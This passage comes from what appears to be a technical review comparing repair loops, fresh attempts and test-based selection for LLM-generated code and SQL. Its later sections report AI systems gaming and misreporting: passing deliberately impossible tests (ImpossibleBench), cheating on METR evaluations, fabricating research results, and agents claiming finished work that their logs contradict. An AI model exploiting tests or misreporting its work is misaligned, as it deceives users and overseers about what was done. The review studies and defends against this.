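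Liu and colleagues built MIRA themselves, and they had to adapt TK-Boost, which normally works inside a text-to-SQL system rather than on finished queries. TK-Boost may do better in its original setting. The repair and regression rates can also change with the system that writes the queries, so the break-even points are approximate.

Stopping the repair loop as soon as the code passes a test can protect correct code. McAndrews tested models without this rule, making them revise every program for three rounds. Llama 3.2 3B broke 33 of the 76 programs that were correct at the start (43%), and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B broke 19 of 132 (14%). In almost every round, the models broke more programs than they repaired. With the rule, one round of repair raised Llama 3.2 3B's total from 76 solved problems to 90.

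But the rule also protects incorrect programs that pass, such as Query 2. A false failure can cause the loop to break correct code. If the reference answer to the March question wrongly counts orders, the loop reports that Query 3 should have returned 3 instead of 2. A model could easily make the query pass by changing it to `COUNT(*)`, and the loop would then record a successful repair even though the right answer had become a wrong one.

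How often a repair starts from a patch that didn't need one depends on the test. In the earlier patch example, this would be about one repair in six with the faulty test and about one in 33 with the good test.

### When to stop

A repair loop also needs a rule for when to stop if the code never passes. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two repairs accounted for 76% to 95% of the total gain, depending on the model and benchmark. Dai and colleagues found that progress levelled off after two or three rounds. Dolcetti and colleagues allowed six rounds and also saw progress level off, because the models either stopped fixing anything or kept adding new errors and removing them again.

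A long loop can waste most of its repairs on queries it never fixes. Vo and colleagues allowed seven repairs per query, and a loop without any memory of earlier queries used an average of 6.08 repairs for each of the 425 wrong Spider queries, or about 2,585 in total. It fixed 77 queries. The other 348 used all seven repairs, which makes 2,436, or 94% of the total. The 77 successes therefore took about 149 repairs, or just under two each. On BIRD, 96% of the repairs went to queries that the loop never fixed.

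A limit of two or three repairs therefore seems a sensible default. The loop can stop earlier if the model returns the same code again or the same error recurs. A fresh attempt may then be a better use of the remaining budget. If no version passes, the loop should return the best one with the failed check, so that the user doesn't mistake it for a success.

In all these experiments, the benchmark's tests or reference answers determined whether the code was right. Without a reference answer, a text-to-SQL loop in production may stop as soon as a query runs, even if it is wrong.

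### Storing verified repairs

A repair loop normally discards its repair when it finishes, so the model may have to rediscover the same fix for the next query. Vo and colleagues' MERIT system stores a repair after the benchmark's evaluator has confirmed it. When a later query fails, the model sees up to three similar repairs from earlier queries, along with one failed attempt.

| Version | Accuracy on Spider | Accuracy on BIRD |
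|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.90% | 38.40% |
| Repair without memory | 66.34% | 47.35% |
| Repair with MERIT | 69.79% | 48.44% |

Memory clearly helped on Spider, where the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.97 to 4.96 points, but on BIRD the interval reached down to zero. MERIT organizes past repairs by type of error and by whether they worked, but this made little difference. A simpler system that only retrieved similar past repairs did about as well. On BIRD, a version that had the model write reflections on its failures did better than both, at 51.24%. MERIT also used about twice as many tokens as repair without memory.

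Repairs from the same database were the most useful. When MERIT could retrieve repairs only from other databases, its accuracy on BIRD fell to 45.70%, lower than with no memory. Examples from an unrelated database may have interfered with the repair.

A stored repair can also break a correct query that resembles the old one but doesn't share its mistake. Liu and colleagues give the example of a past correction that counted each customer once, left out customers without orders and left out inactive customers. A new query needs only the first of these changes, so copying the whole correction would wrongly drop some of the customers the user asked for.

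MIRA therefore splits each past correction into separate repairs. It undoes one change at a time, keeps the others in place, and checks the question and the database to see whether that change was necessary. Each stored repair describes when it applies and what to look for in the database. MIRA reuses a repair only if a model finds that the new question requires the same behaviour and the new query makes the same mistake. The model can run a small query to look up a missing fact. If the rewritten query does not run, MIRA keeps the original.

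Liu and colleagues tested these precautions on 371 BIRD queries. The full system repaired 42 queries and broke 3. Without the check before reuse, it repaired 40 but broke 14. When it stored whole corrections instead of separate repairs, it repaired 29 and broke 10.

Both systems need confirmation that a repair is correct before reusing it. MERIT relies on the benchmark's evaluator, and MIRA had confirmed corrections from about a quarter of each database's questions. In production, that confirmation would have to come from users or experts. A system that stored every repair that ran without an error could save the change from Query 1 to Query 2, and then repeat the `COUNT(*)` mistake whenever someone asked about customers.

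## When is a fresh attempt better than a repair?

A fresh attempt is better when the failed code would mislead the model more than the runtime result would help it. Small models usually do at least as well by starting again, while somewhat larger ones do about as well or slightly better with repairs. With either strategy, a system that returns the first program that passes will sometimes return a wrong one, and more attempts cannot remove that risk.

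### Why the budget has to be equal

A repair loop gets more attempts than a single try, so a higher score doesn't prove that the feedback helped. Suppose a model solves a task on half of its attempts. A second independent attempt would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.5², or 75%, so a repair that raises it to 70% helps less than a fresh attempt would.

Comparing the success rates of repairs and first attempts works for one task but not for an average over many, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is 50%, but nine out of ten first failures are on hard tasks, so a fresh attempt after a failure succeeds only 18% of the time. A repair that works on 30% of failures would then be the better choice. We have to try both strategies on the same tasks to find out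 which is better.

The comparison between fresh attempts and repairs depends on whether the budget is measured in programs, tokens or money. A repair prompt is longer than the original prompt because it includes the failed code. In a large repository, though, a fresh attempt may have to repeat exploration that a repair could reuse.

### An early comparison with GPT-4

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of repairs and fresh attempts in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They gave Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 problems from HumanEval and APPS. Each model wrote first drafts, then explained and repaired the ones that failed. They compared the result with the same number of programs written independently by the same model.

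Whether repair beat fresh attempts on APPS depended on how many drafts GPT-4 wrote and how many times it tried to repair each one. With ten drafts and one repair of each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues suggest that writing more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is close enough to a correct program to be repaired.

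The benefit of repair over fresh attempts was hard to predict. GPT-3.5 did up to 34% better with repairs than with fresh attempts on the competition-level APPS problems, but at most 3% better on HumanEval, where it was already near its ceiling. Repairs succeed more often on easier tasks, but so do fresh attempts.

The quality of the explanation mattered more consistently. When human programmers explained GPT-4's mistakes instead of GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A repair may therefore fail because the model misunderstood the mistake, even if it could have written the fix.

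### What failed code does to a small model

A repair prompt combines the failed code, the runtime result and an instruction to try again. İşcan separated these parts in an experiment with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The experiment used 290 units, each pairing a task with a model whose eight earlier samples had all failed the visible tests.

For each unit, the model wrote four more programs under each of five conditions. A unit counted as solved under a condition if at least one of the four programs passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden tests.

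| What the model saw besides the task | Units solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 |
| Failed code and up to six tests it had failed | 26 |
| The failed tests without the code | 15 |
| Failed code and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed code alone | 8 |

Fresh attempts solved 25 units that repairs given only the failed code did not, and missed 7 that those repairs solved, for a net gain of 18. If the two conditions were equally good, a split at least this favorable to fresh attempts would occur about once in a thousand experiments. Adding the failed tests to the repair prompt also gained 18 units over the code alone, with 21 newly solved and 3 lost.

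The placebo tests whether the content of the test results mattered, or only the presence of extra text. It kept the same code, instruction and layout, but replaced each failed test with a general remark about meeting the requirements. Repair with the real test results solved 15 more units than repair with the placebo, which suggests that their content helped.

The three conditions with code also included an instruction to write a corrected, different solution. To test whether this instruction caused the harm, İşcan added it to the original task without any code. The models then solved 23 units, close to the 26 they solved with fresh attempts. The harm therefore came from the code or from the longer prompt it required, but the experiment does not separate these two causes.

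### Why the tie does not prove equivalence

Fresh attempts and repairs that used the code and its test results each solved 26 units, but both solved only six of the same units. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, or about 13 units either way. An experiment of this size might produce a tie even if one method were considerably better than the other.

The small overlap also doesn't show that the two methods suit different tasks. Solving these units took luck, so two runs of the same method would also solve different ones. When İşcan repeated an earlier comparison of fresh attempts with bare code on the same units, the net gain was 18 both times, but the split changed from 28–10 to 25–7.

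The results were weaker on other tasks. In a separate sample of 60 units, fresh attempts beat bare code by one unit, and the placebo beat the real test results by two units. That sample was too small to overturn the main result, but it gives little reason to expect the same gains on other tasks.

It may be better to repair a program that nearly works and start over when it fails every test. Among the 159 units where the best earlier program had passed no visible tests, the model solved eight fewer when shown the code with its test results than when it started fresh. Among the 109 where the program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, the model solved ten more. However, İşcan noticed this pattern only after the experiment. When he tested it on 69 near misses with new samples, showing the model the code with test results led to six more solved units than fresh attempts, which could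 be chance, and only one more than the placebo.

### Copying a bad first attempt

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran a similar experiment on all 378 tasks in MBPP+, including easy ones. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote one program per task, with up to eight retries if it failed.

| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
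| Original task only (fresh attempt) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed code and a bare failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed code and test result | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test results gained 12.2 points over no retries, while fresh attempts gained 18.3. For the largest model, the differences between retry methods were small enough that they could be due to chance. Fresh attempts produced the fewest output tokens at every model size, and written diagnoses used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many.

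When a model saw its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Verma calls this anchoring, in which the model makes a small edit to a program that may need a different approach. Asking the model to write a diagnosis first reduced the copying somewhat.

Long prompts could be an alternative explanation, since any extra code may distract small models. Verma tested this by adding solutions from two other tasks to the prompt, which made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the test used first attempts rather than retries.

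Seeing the failed code did less harm to stronger models. Across six setups, including two DeepSeek-Coder models, it lowered accuracy by 13.8 points for the model with the lowest first-attempt accuracy and by 1.9 points for the one with the highest. Part of this trend arises because a weaker model fails more tasks, so more of its results depend on retries. As a share of the tasks that failed at first, the loss was between 14% and 18% for the four weakest setups, then 11% and 7% for the two strongest. This fits Verma's explanation that a better model's failed program is a better starting point, but two setups are little evidence for a general rule.

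İşcan and Verma agree that showing small models only the failed code hurts their performance, but they disagree on whether adding test results helps. In Verma's main experiment, including the test result gave gains of 0 to 2.6 points over a bare failure notice, none of them statistically significant. The larger models tested by Dai and colleagues did benefit from test results, but that experiment didn't compare repairs with fresh attempts.

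### Larger models

Arimbur compared up to five attempts in a repair loop, including the first draft, with five fresh attempts on HumanEval.

| Model | Repair | Fresh attempts | Tokens for repair | Tokens for fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
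| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair did worse than fresh attempts for the smallest model and at least as well for the others. This fits Verma's trend, but the largest gap is only six problems out of 164. The models also always chose the most probable next token when writing repairs but sampled randomly when writing fresh attempts, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of randomness.

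Repair used fewer tokens than fresh attempts, but the repair loop stopped once a program passed, while the fresh-attempt count apparently includes all five samples for every problem. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 236 programs in the repair loop and 820 as fresh attempts, at about 282 tokens per fresh attempt. The 112,000 tokens used for repair would have been enough for almost 400 fresh attempts. If fresh attempts had also stopped once a program passed, they might well have used fewer tokens than repair, as they did in Verma's experiment.

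None of these comparisons includes a 2026 frontier model. Arimbur measured repair on two Gemini models but left them out of this comparison because the extra samples would have cost too much. All four studies also use short, self-contained problems. A stronger model may understand a failure better and be less likely to copy a bad approach, so the results for small models are a poor guide to what a current coding agent should do in a repository.

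A system can combine repairs and fresh attempts. For example, it can write several drafts, repair each once, and start again if the repairs fail or barely change the code. Arimbur describes a method called REx that chooses between the two as it goes. It treats the decision as a trade-off between improving a promising program and exploring a new one.

### Choosing among several candidates

Several fresh attempts are useful only if something can pick out a correct one. In the comparisons above, the benchmark's tests did this. The selection method matters a lot. In Chen and colleagues' Codex experiment, choosing with the tests solved far more problems than choosing by the model's confidence.

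If nobody has written tests, a system can still run all the candidates and compare their behaviour. CodeT, an early method for general-purpose code, looked for agreement between generated programs and generated tests. For SQL, execution voting is simpler:

1. Generate several queries and run them on the same database.
2. Discard the ones that cause errors.
3. Group the rest by result.
4. Return a query from the largest group.

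Voting helps if the right result is the model's most common one. Suppose that, for the March question, a model writes Query 3, the correct query, half the time, Query 2 30% of the time and Query 1 20% of the time. A single attempt is right 50% of the time, but a vote among 100 attempts almost always chooses Query 3. If the rates for Queries 2 and 3 are swapped, a single attempt is right 30% of the time and the vote is almost always wrong. More samples make the vote more stable but cannot correct a misunderstanding that most of the queries share.

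The database also limits what a vote can detect. On the shortened orders table, Query 2 and Query 3 both return 2 and fall into the same group. Jha and colleagues therefore add structural checks and a search for databases that separate the candidates. Their results on Spider include three ways to choose from the same 16 queries per question:

| Selection method | Correct first answers out of 1,034 |
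|---|---|
| A model ranks the whole list | 615 (59.5%) |
| Matching results, plus a model's judgment in some cases | 679 (65.7%) |
| Matching results, plus structural checks and a search for separating databases | 707 (68.4%) |

The model's ranking got 64 fewer questions right than the method that also used matching results. On BIRD, the ranking scored 61.0% and the combined method scored 68.5%. These are single runs with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance. They support giving execution results more weight than a model's ranking when choosing among queries, although the model's judgment may also have helped the combined method.

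The search for separating databases seems more useful than the structural checks. When half of the 16 candidates came from query plans, grouping queries by structure as well as by result gave four fewer correct answers than grouping by result alone. Adding the search then gave 12 more correct answers. For 66 questions, the full system ranked a correct query second, behind an incorrect one, so better selection could have gained those answers without generating more queries.

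### The ceiling set by false passes

Suppose a system keeps making fresh attempts until one passes the tests, then returns it. On each attempt, the program is correct and passes with probability c, or is wrong and passes with probability w. Once a program passes, the probability that it is correct is:

c / (c + w)

Extra attempts make it more likely that something will pass, but they do not change this fraction. The probability of returning a correct program within k independent attempts is:

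[c / (c + w)] × [1 − (1 − c − w)ᵏ]

If c is 0.2 and w is 0.1, the system can return a correct program at most two thirds of the time.

| Maximum attempts | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 34% | 17% | 49% |
| 5 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Better testing can raise this ceiling. Suppose the system adds a second test that accepts 95% of the correct programs that passed the first test but only 15% of the wrong programs that passed it. Then c becomes 0.19 and w becomes 0.015, and the ceiling rises to 93%.

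When wrong programs can pass, false failures lower the maximum share of returned programs that are correct. In the original example, rejecting half of the correct programs reduces c to 0.1, so only half of the returned programs would be correct. If no wrong program can pass, false failures only increase the number of attempts the system needs.

The same problem affects repair loops, although c and w can change after each repair. In İşcan's experiment, fresh attempts produced a program that passed the visible tests on 42 units, but on 16 of these no program also passed the hidden tests. For code with test results, the figures were 35 and 9. The two methods therefore tied at 26 units when both sets of tests were counted, although fresh attempts led by seven on the visible tests alone.

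### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for models from that period. They generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They counted a program as passing if it met the benchmark's original tests, and as correct if it also passed the much larger set in HumanEval+ or MBPP+.

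Weaker models had more false passes, where an incorrect program passed the tests. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than a single, unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. With these tests, such a model could not catch up with GPT-4o, however many attempts it made. In one false pass, the task was to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but the program also converted decimals to whole numbers. This error went undetected because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

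The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests could narrow the gap between the models. The larger test sets may also miss some mistakes, which would make the true ceilings lower. The models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the formula for the ceiling still does.

### How many attempts are worth making

The best number of attempts also depends on the harm a wrong program does. Suppose a correct program earns 1, a wrong one costs C, and returning nothing earns 0. If every task has the same c and w, the expected reward after k attempts is:

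[(c − Cw) / (c + w)] × [1 − (1 − c − w)ᵏ]

Only the second bracket depends on k, and it grows as k increases. So if c is greater than Cw and attempts are free to run, the system should keep trying until something passes. If c is less than Cw, it should not try at all. With c = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the threshold is C = 2.

A limit between one attempt and unlimited attempts makes sense when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose C is 4, half the tasks are easy, with c = 0.8 and w = 0.02, and the other half are hard, with c = 0.01 and w = 0.02. The average reward is 0.33 with one attempt, 0.36 with two, 0.33 with three and −0.73 with unlimited attempts. The first two attempts solve nearly all the easy tasks, and after that most new passes are wrong programs for hard tasks.

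Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. They shuffled each model's 200 samples per task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on attempts. The best limit was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and at a high enough penalty it was zero.

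The Code Llama and Command models were exceptions. Their false passes rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best limit on attempts was much higher for them when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. A developer would need to measure false passes with a separate, stronger set of tests before choosing a limit.

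## What if the model writes, predicts or exploits the tests?

A runtime result deserves more trust than a model's assessment of its own code largely because the model doesn't control the result. The model gains some control if it chooses the expected answer, predicts the result instead of running the code, fits its code to the test, or writes the only report of what happened. In these cases the user may still see a pass, but it partly reflects the model's assessment of its own work.

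### One misunderstanding, two mistakes

Suppose a model misreads the March question as a request for the number of orders. It writes Query 2, which counts rows, and a test that expects 3 on the full orders table. The database runs Query 2 and returns 3, so the query passes. Query 3, which correctly returns 2, would fail the same test. The expected value came from the same misreading as Query 2, so the pass shows only that the two agree.

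Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, work out when a pass on a model-written test is evidence of correctness. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. Let ρ be the share of tests that are correct, ε₁ the probability that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and ε₂ the probability that it passes an incorrect test. A pass then raises the odds that the program is correct only if:

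ρ > ε₂ / (1 − ε₁ + ε₂)

Suppose ε₁ is 0.3. If programs and tests make unrelated mistakes, they rarely agree on a wrong answer, so ε₂ might be 0.1. A pass is then useful if more than 12.5% of the tests are correct. If shared misunderstandings raise ε₂ to 0.6, more than 46% of the tests must be correct.

### Debugging with the model's own tests

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests for every problem, using only the problem's description. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, for up to two rounds.

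On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but all ten for a problem were right only 59.1% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 34%. The wrong tests were therefore concentrated in certain problems, presumably the ones GPT-4o found hard or had misread. Its programs for those problems are also more likely to be wrong, so the tests are least reliable when the user most needs them to catch errors.

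GPT-4o's own tests were a poor guide to whether its programs were correct on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o solved 89% of the easy problems at the first attempt, but 63% of those correct programs failed its tests. A program for an easy problem that failed still had an 87% chance of being correct. On the hard problems, 94% of the failing programs were wrong, the same share as among all the programs, so a failure added no information. About 3% of the programs passed, and all of them were wrong.

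The next table shows accuracy on HumanEval+ after two rounds of debugging. The figures for trusted tests come from an earlier version of the paper, in which Chen and colleagues also gave the models feedback from the benchmark's tests. These tests presumably overlap with the ones used for grading, so the trusted-test column is a best case.

| Model | No debugging | Trusted tests | Model's own tests | Trace without a verdict |
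|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

All four models improved with trusted tests and got worse with tests they wrote themselves. In both cases, the feedback included the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. A wrong expected output is more harmful than a simple failure notice because it gives the model a specific wrong answer to produce. With its own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 79.3% when it received the full feedback and to 86.6% when it learned only that its program had failed.

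One example from the paper is a function that shifts a number's digits to the right, or reverses them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returns 54321, but it fails the model's test, which wrongly expects 51234. The program does have a bug, because it also reverses the digits when the shift is exactly 5, but none of the three tests shown covers that case.

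For the last column of the table, the researchers gave the model a test input and a trace of each variable's value as the program ran, but not the expected output or whether the program had passed. The model then had to decide whether the program was right. This kept wrong expected outputs out of the feedback and avoided most of the damage.

However, the traces did little to improve the programs. On HumanEval+, three models each solved one more of the 164 problems, a gain of 0.6 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three fewer. On LiveCodeBench, all four models gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points after two rounds. GPT-4o gained more, 3.1 points, when it was told only that its programs had failed its own tests. Most of its programs for the harder problems were wrong, so asking for a revision was usually sensible whatever the test results.

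### Revising the tests along with the code

CoSPlay, the system that Hu and colleagues built, treats the model's tests as suspect and revises them together with the programs. It starts with 16 programs and 16 tests. For each test input, the model works out the answer four times, and the system keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. It then runs every program on every test and repeats these steps for up to five rounds:

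1. Replace any program that fails every test.
2. Find the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none of them pass, and have the model write a new one. The old test may share a mistake with the few programs that pass it.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all of them pass, and have the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or every program fails.

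If several programs are tied at the end, the system runs them on new inputs and chooses one from the group that agrees most.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3% across four sets of competition problems, and the accuracy of the final chosen program rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. That is a large gain in accuracy for a method that uses no trusted tests, although the average program improved by only 4.3 points. Some of the improvement in the tests may come from dropping difficult ones. Hu and colleagues note that the agreement rule can discard useful tests because their answers are hard for the model to work out.

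Like voting, CoSPlay relies on the majority being right. Suppose 12 of 16 queries for the March question count orders and four correctly count customers, and the tests include one that wrongly expects 3 and one that correctly expects 2. The second step could replace the correct test because only four queries pass it. The third step could then report that the four correct queries should have returned 3. If all 16 queries counted orders, the fourth step would discard the correct test because every query failed it.

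On the competition problems, tests that more programs passed were more likely to be correct, and wrong programs tended to disagree with one another. But Hu and colleagues warn that pass counts stop indicating correctness if the model is too weak for the task.

A strong model has less room to improve. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 68.2%, and nearly all of the gain came from the hardest of the four benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 39.3% to 50.0%.

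### Can a model predict the run instead?

Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, challenge the need to run code while writing it. Their method, DryRUN, generates a program without running it. The model writes a plan, revises it twice and turns it into code. It then makes up an input, works through the code line by line and predicts the value of each variable. It uses these predictions to revise the plan and the code. After two such rounds, it polishes the program.

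One experiment compared DryRUN with CodeSIM, which runs each program on the example tests in the problem description and asks the model to trace any failure. It used 80 LiveCodeBench problems, with the examples removed for DryRUN. With GPT-5 mini, DryRUN solved 67.5% and CodeSIM 64.2%. That difference could easily be chance, since CodeSIM's score had a standard deviation of 7.5 points over three runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, DryRUN solved 69.6% and CodeSIM 74.6%. That difference was larger than either method's standard deviation, so CodeSIM may really be better with that model. DryRUN also used 30% fewer tokens.

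This is a good result for a method that never sees a test or runs its code. When asked directly for a program, also without examples, GPT-5 mini solved only 46.3% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash 62.9%. DryRUN also avoids a weakness of CodeSIM, which stops as soon as a program passes the examples. On hard problems, CodeSIM produced more programs that passed the examples but failed the hidden tests. Passing a few easy examples can therefore be a poor reason to stop revising a program.

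But the imagined runs contributed very little. Silva and Perera tested each stage with GPT-5 mini on the 37 hard problems, with three attempts per problem (111 in total).

| Stages included | Attempts solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 31 |
| Plan | 48 |
| Plan with two revisions | 54 |
| The same, with one imagined run | 53 |
| The same, with two imagined runs | 55 |
| Full method, with final polish | 59 |

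Planning added 23 successes, the two imagined runs added one and the polish added four. Silva and Perera suggest that the polish repairs mistakes that the earlier revisions introduced. They did not test planning and polishing without the imagined runs, and that combination might have done just as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for planning than for replacing execution with prediction.

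The models in DryRUN also struggled to trace large numbers and long calculations, and the inputs they chose were easy to follow. A program that is too slow or fails only on large inputs could easily pass such a check. With the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DryRUN solved 6 of the 18 easy problems, while CodeSIM solved 13. DryRUN wrote its programs without running them, but the researchers still had to run hidden tests to find out which ones were correct.

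Silva and Perera propose running the code afterwards to check the model's predictions. This can correct a model's misunderstanding of the code, but not of the question. Suppose a model writes Query 2 because it thinks `COUNT(*)` counts each customer once. It would predict 2 for the orders table, but the database would return 3, exposing the mistake. A model that had misread the question as asking for the number of orders would correctly predict 3, so the check would not reveal its mistake.

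### When passing becomes the goal

A test is also less informative when code is optimized to pass it. Some training methods reward a model for programs that pass tests, and a repair loop has the model revise a program until it passes. Both favor any program that passes, including one that violates the request, so the resulting false passes are not accidental like those described earlier.

In the earlier patch example, the good test accepts 15% of incorrect patches, and a pass raises the estimate from 35% to 77%. Suppose a model finds a way to pass the test with half of the incorrect patches that it would have rejected. The test then accepts 57.5% of incorrect patches, and a pass raises the estimate only to 47%. A failure is still strong evidence that a patch is incorrect, because a failing patch has only a 6% chance of being correct.

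This behaviour is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a pass may be honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes an honest pass impossible by changing the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. The one-off version changes one expected value, and the conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The model is instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any pass shows that it violated its instructions.

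For the March question, a one-off change to the test could replace the expected answer of 2 with 5. Query 3 would then fail the test, and a model that followed its instructions would report that the test was faulty. A conflicting change would require the same query on the same table to return both 2 and 5.

A language model made the changes, so the researchers had to check that the altered tasks really were impossible. For SWE-bench, they ran the altered tests on the original solution and on unchanged code. Both should fail, so they removed any task where either one passed. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

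GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. These rates do not measure how many of its passes on ordinary benchmarks come from exploiting the tests, because an ordinary task usually has a legitimate solution. The models are from 2025, so current rates may be quite different.

GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones that told it to stop if the tests were wrong. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict instructions lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%.

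Repeated feedback in a repair loop can lead to more correct patches but also more exploited tests. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the models' average success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate of violations on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### One set of runs, two very different scores

Exploited tests can make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon before the model's release. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task did not allow. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

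| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. Counting an exploit as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

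METR therefore also relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. These facts make METR's conclusions less independent of OpenAI, but they don't show that the conclusions are wrong.

### Reports of work that nobody checked

A model can also misreport a result without touching the tests. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a document about the model's abilities and risks (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

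*AgentSWE*, the source of the false reports described earlier, let coding agents use a few visible cases to test the agents they built, then graded those agents on hidden cases. In the tasks that required a complete new agent, eleven runs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

That gap doesn't mean all eleven agents were built to fit the visible cases. The hidden cases deliberately cover parts of the request that the visible ones leave out, so an agent that did only half the job would show a similar gap. The tasks that required improving an existing agent allow a fairer comparison, because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On these tasks, the average improvement was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of this difference is expected, because the benchmark chose the version that did best on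 the visible cases, and luck probably raised that version's score a little.

Reading the code was a poor substitute for running it. When a model reviewed the new agents' source code, those that scored zero on the hidden cases received an average review score of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the others. These averages exclude the weakest coding agent, which did badly on both measures. When the benchmark ran the new agents, 58% of the runs failed basic checks, nearly always because of an error or a timeout.

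A run that finishes normally can also be misleading. One coding agent modified OpenWiki, a program that writes documentation, to produce five kinds of output. On every hidden case, the program left four of the five empty, passed the basic checks and reported that its work was complete. In 13 of the 33 deliveries that added features to an existing agent, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. A harness that saved only the final message from such a program would have no evidence that the reported work was done.

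### Keeping the check independent

The safeguards below limit the model's influence over different parts of the check.

| Safeguard | What the model can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness records the result | Pass off an imagined or outdated run as a real one | The test may be wrong or weak |
| Hidden tests | Fit its code to known test cases | The tests may require something the request leaves out |
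| Tests the model cannot edit | Change a test to make the code pass | The model may still fit its code to the tests |
| A separately written specification | Decide what counts as correct | Its author may misread the request too |

The harness should record the exact version of the code, the tests it ran and their output, and keep the record where the model cannot change it. It must also rerun the tests after the last edit. *AgentSWE* does this by freezing the finished work and its software environment before the hidden cases run, then checking that neither has changed. This requires another full test run and an isolated environment, which can be slow and expensive for a large repository.

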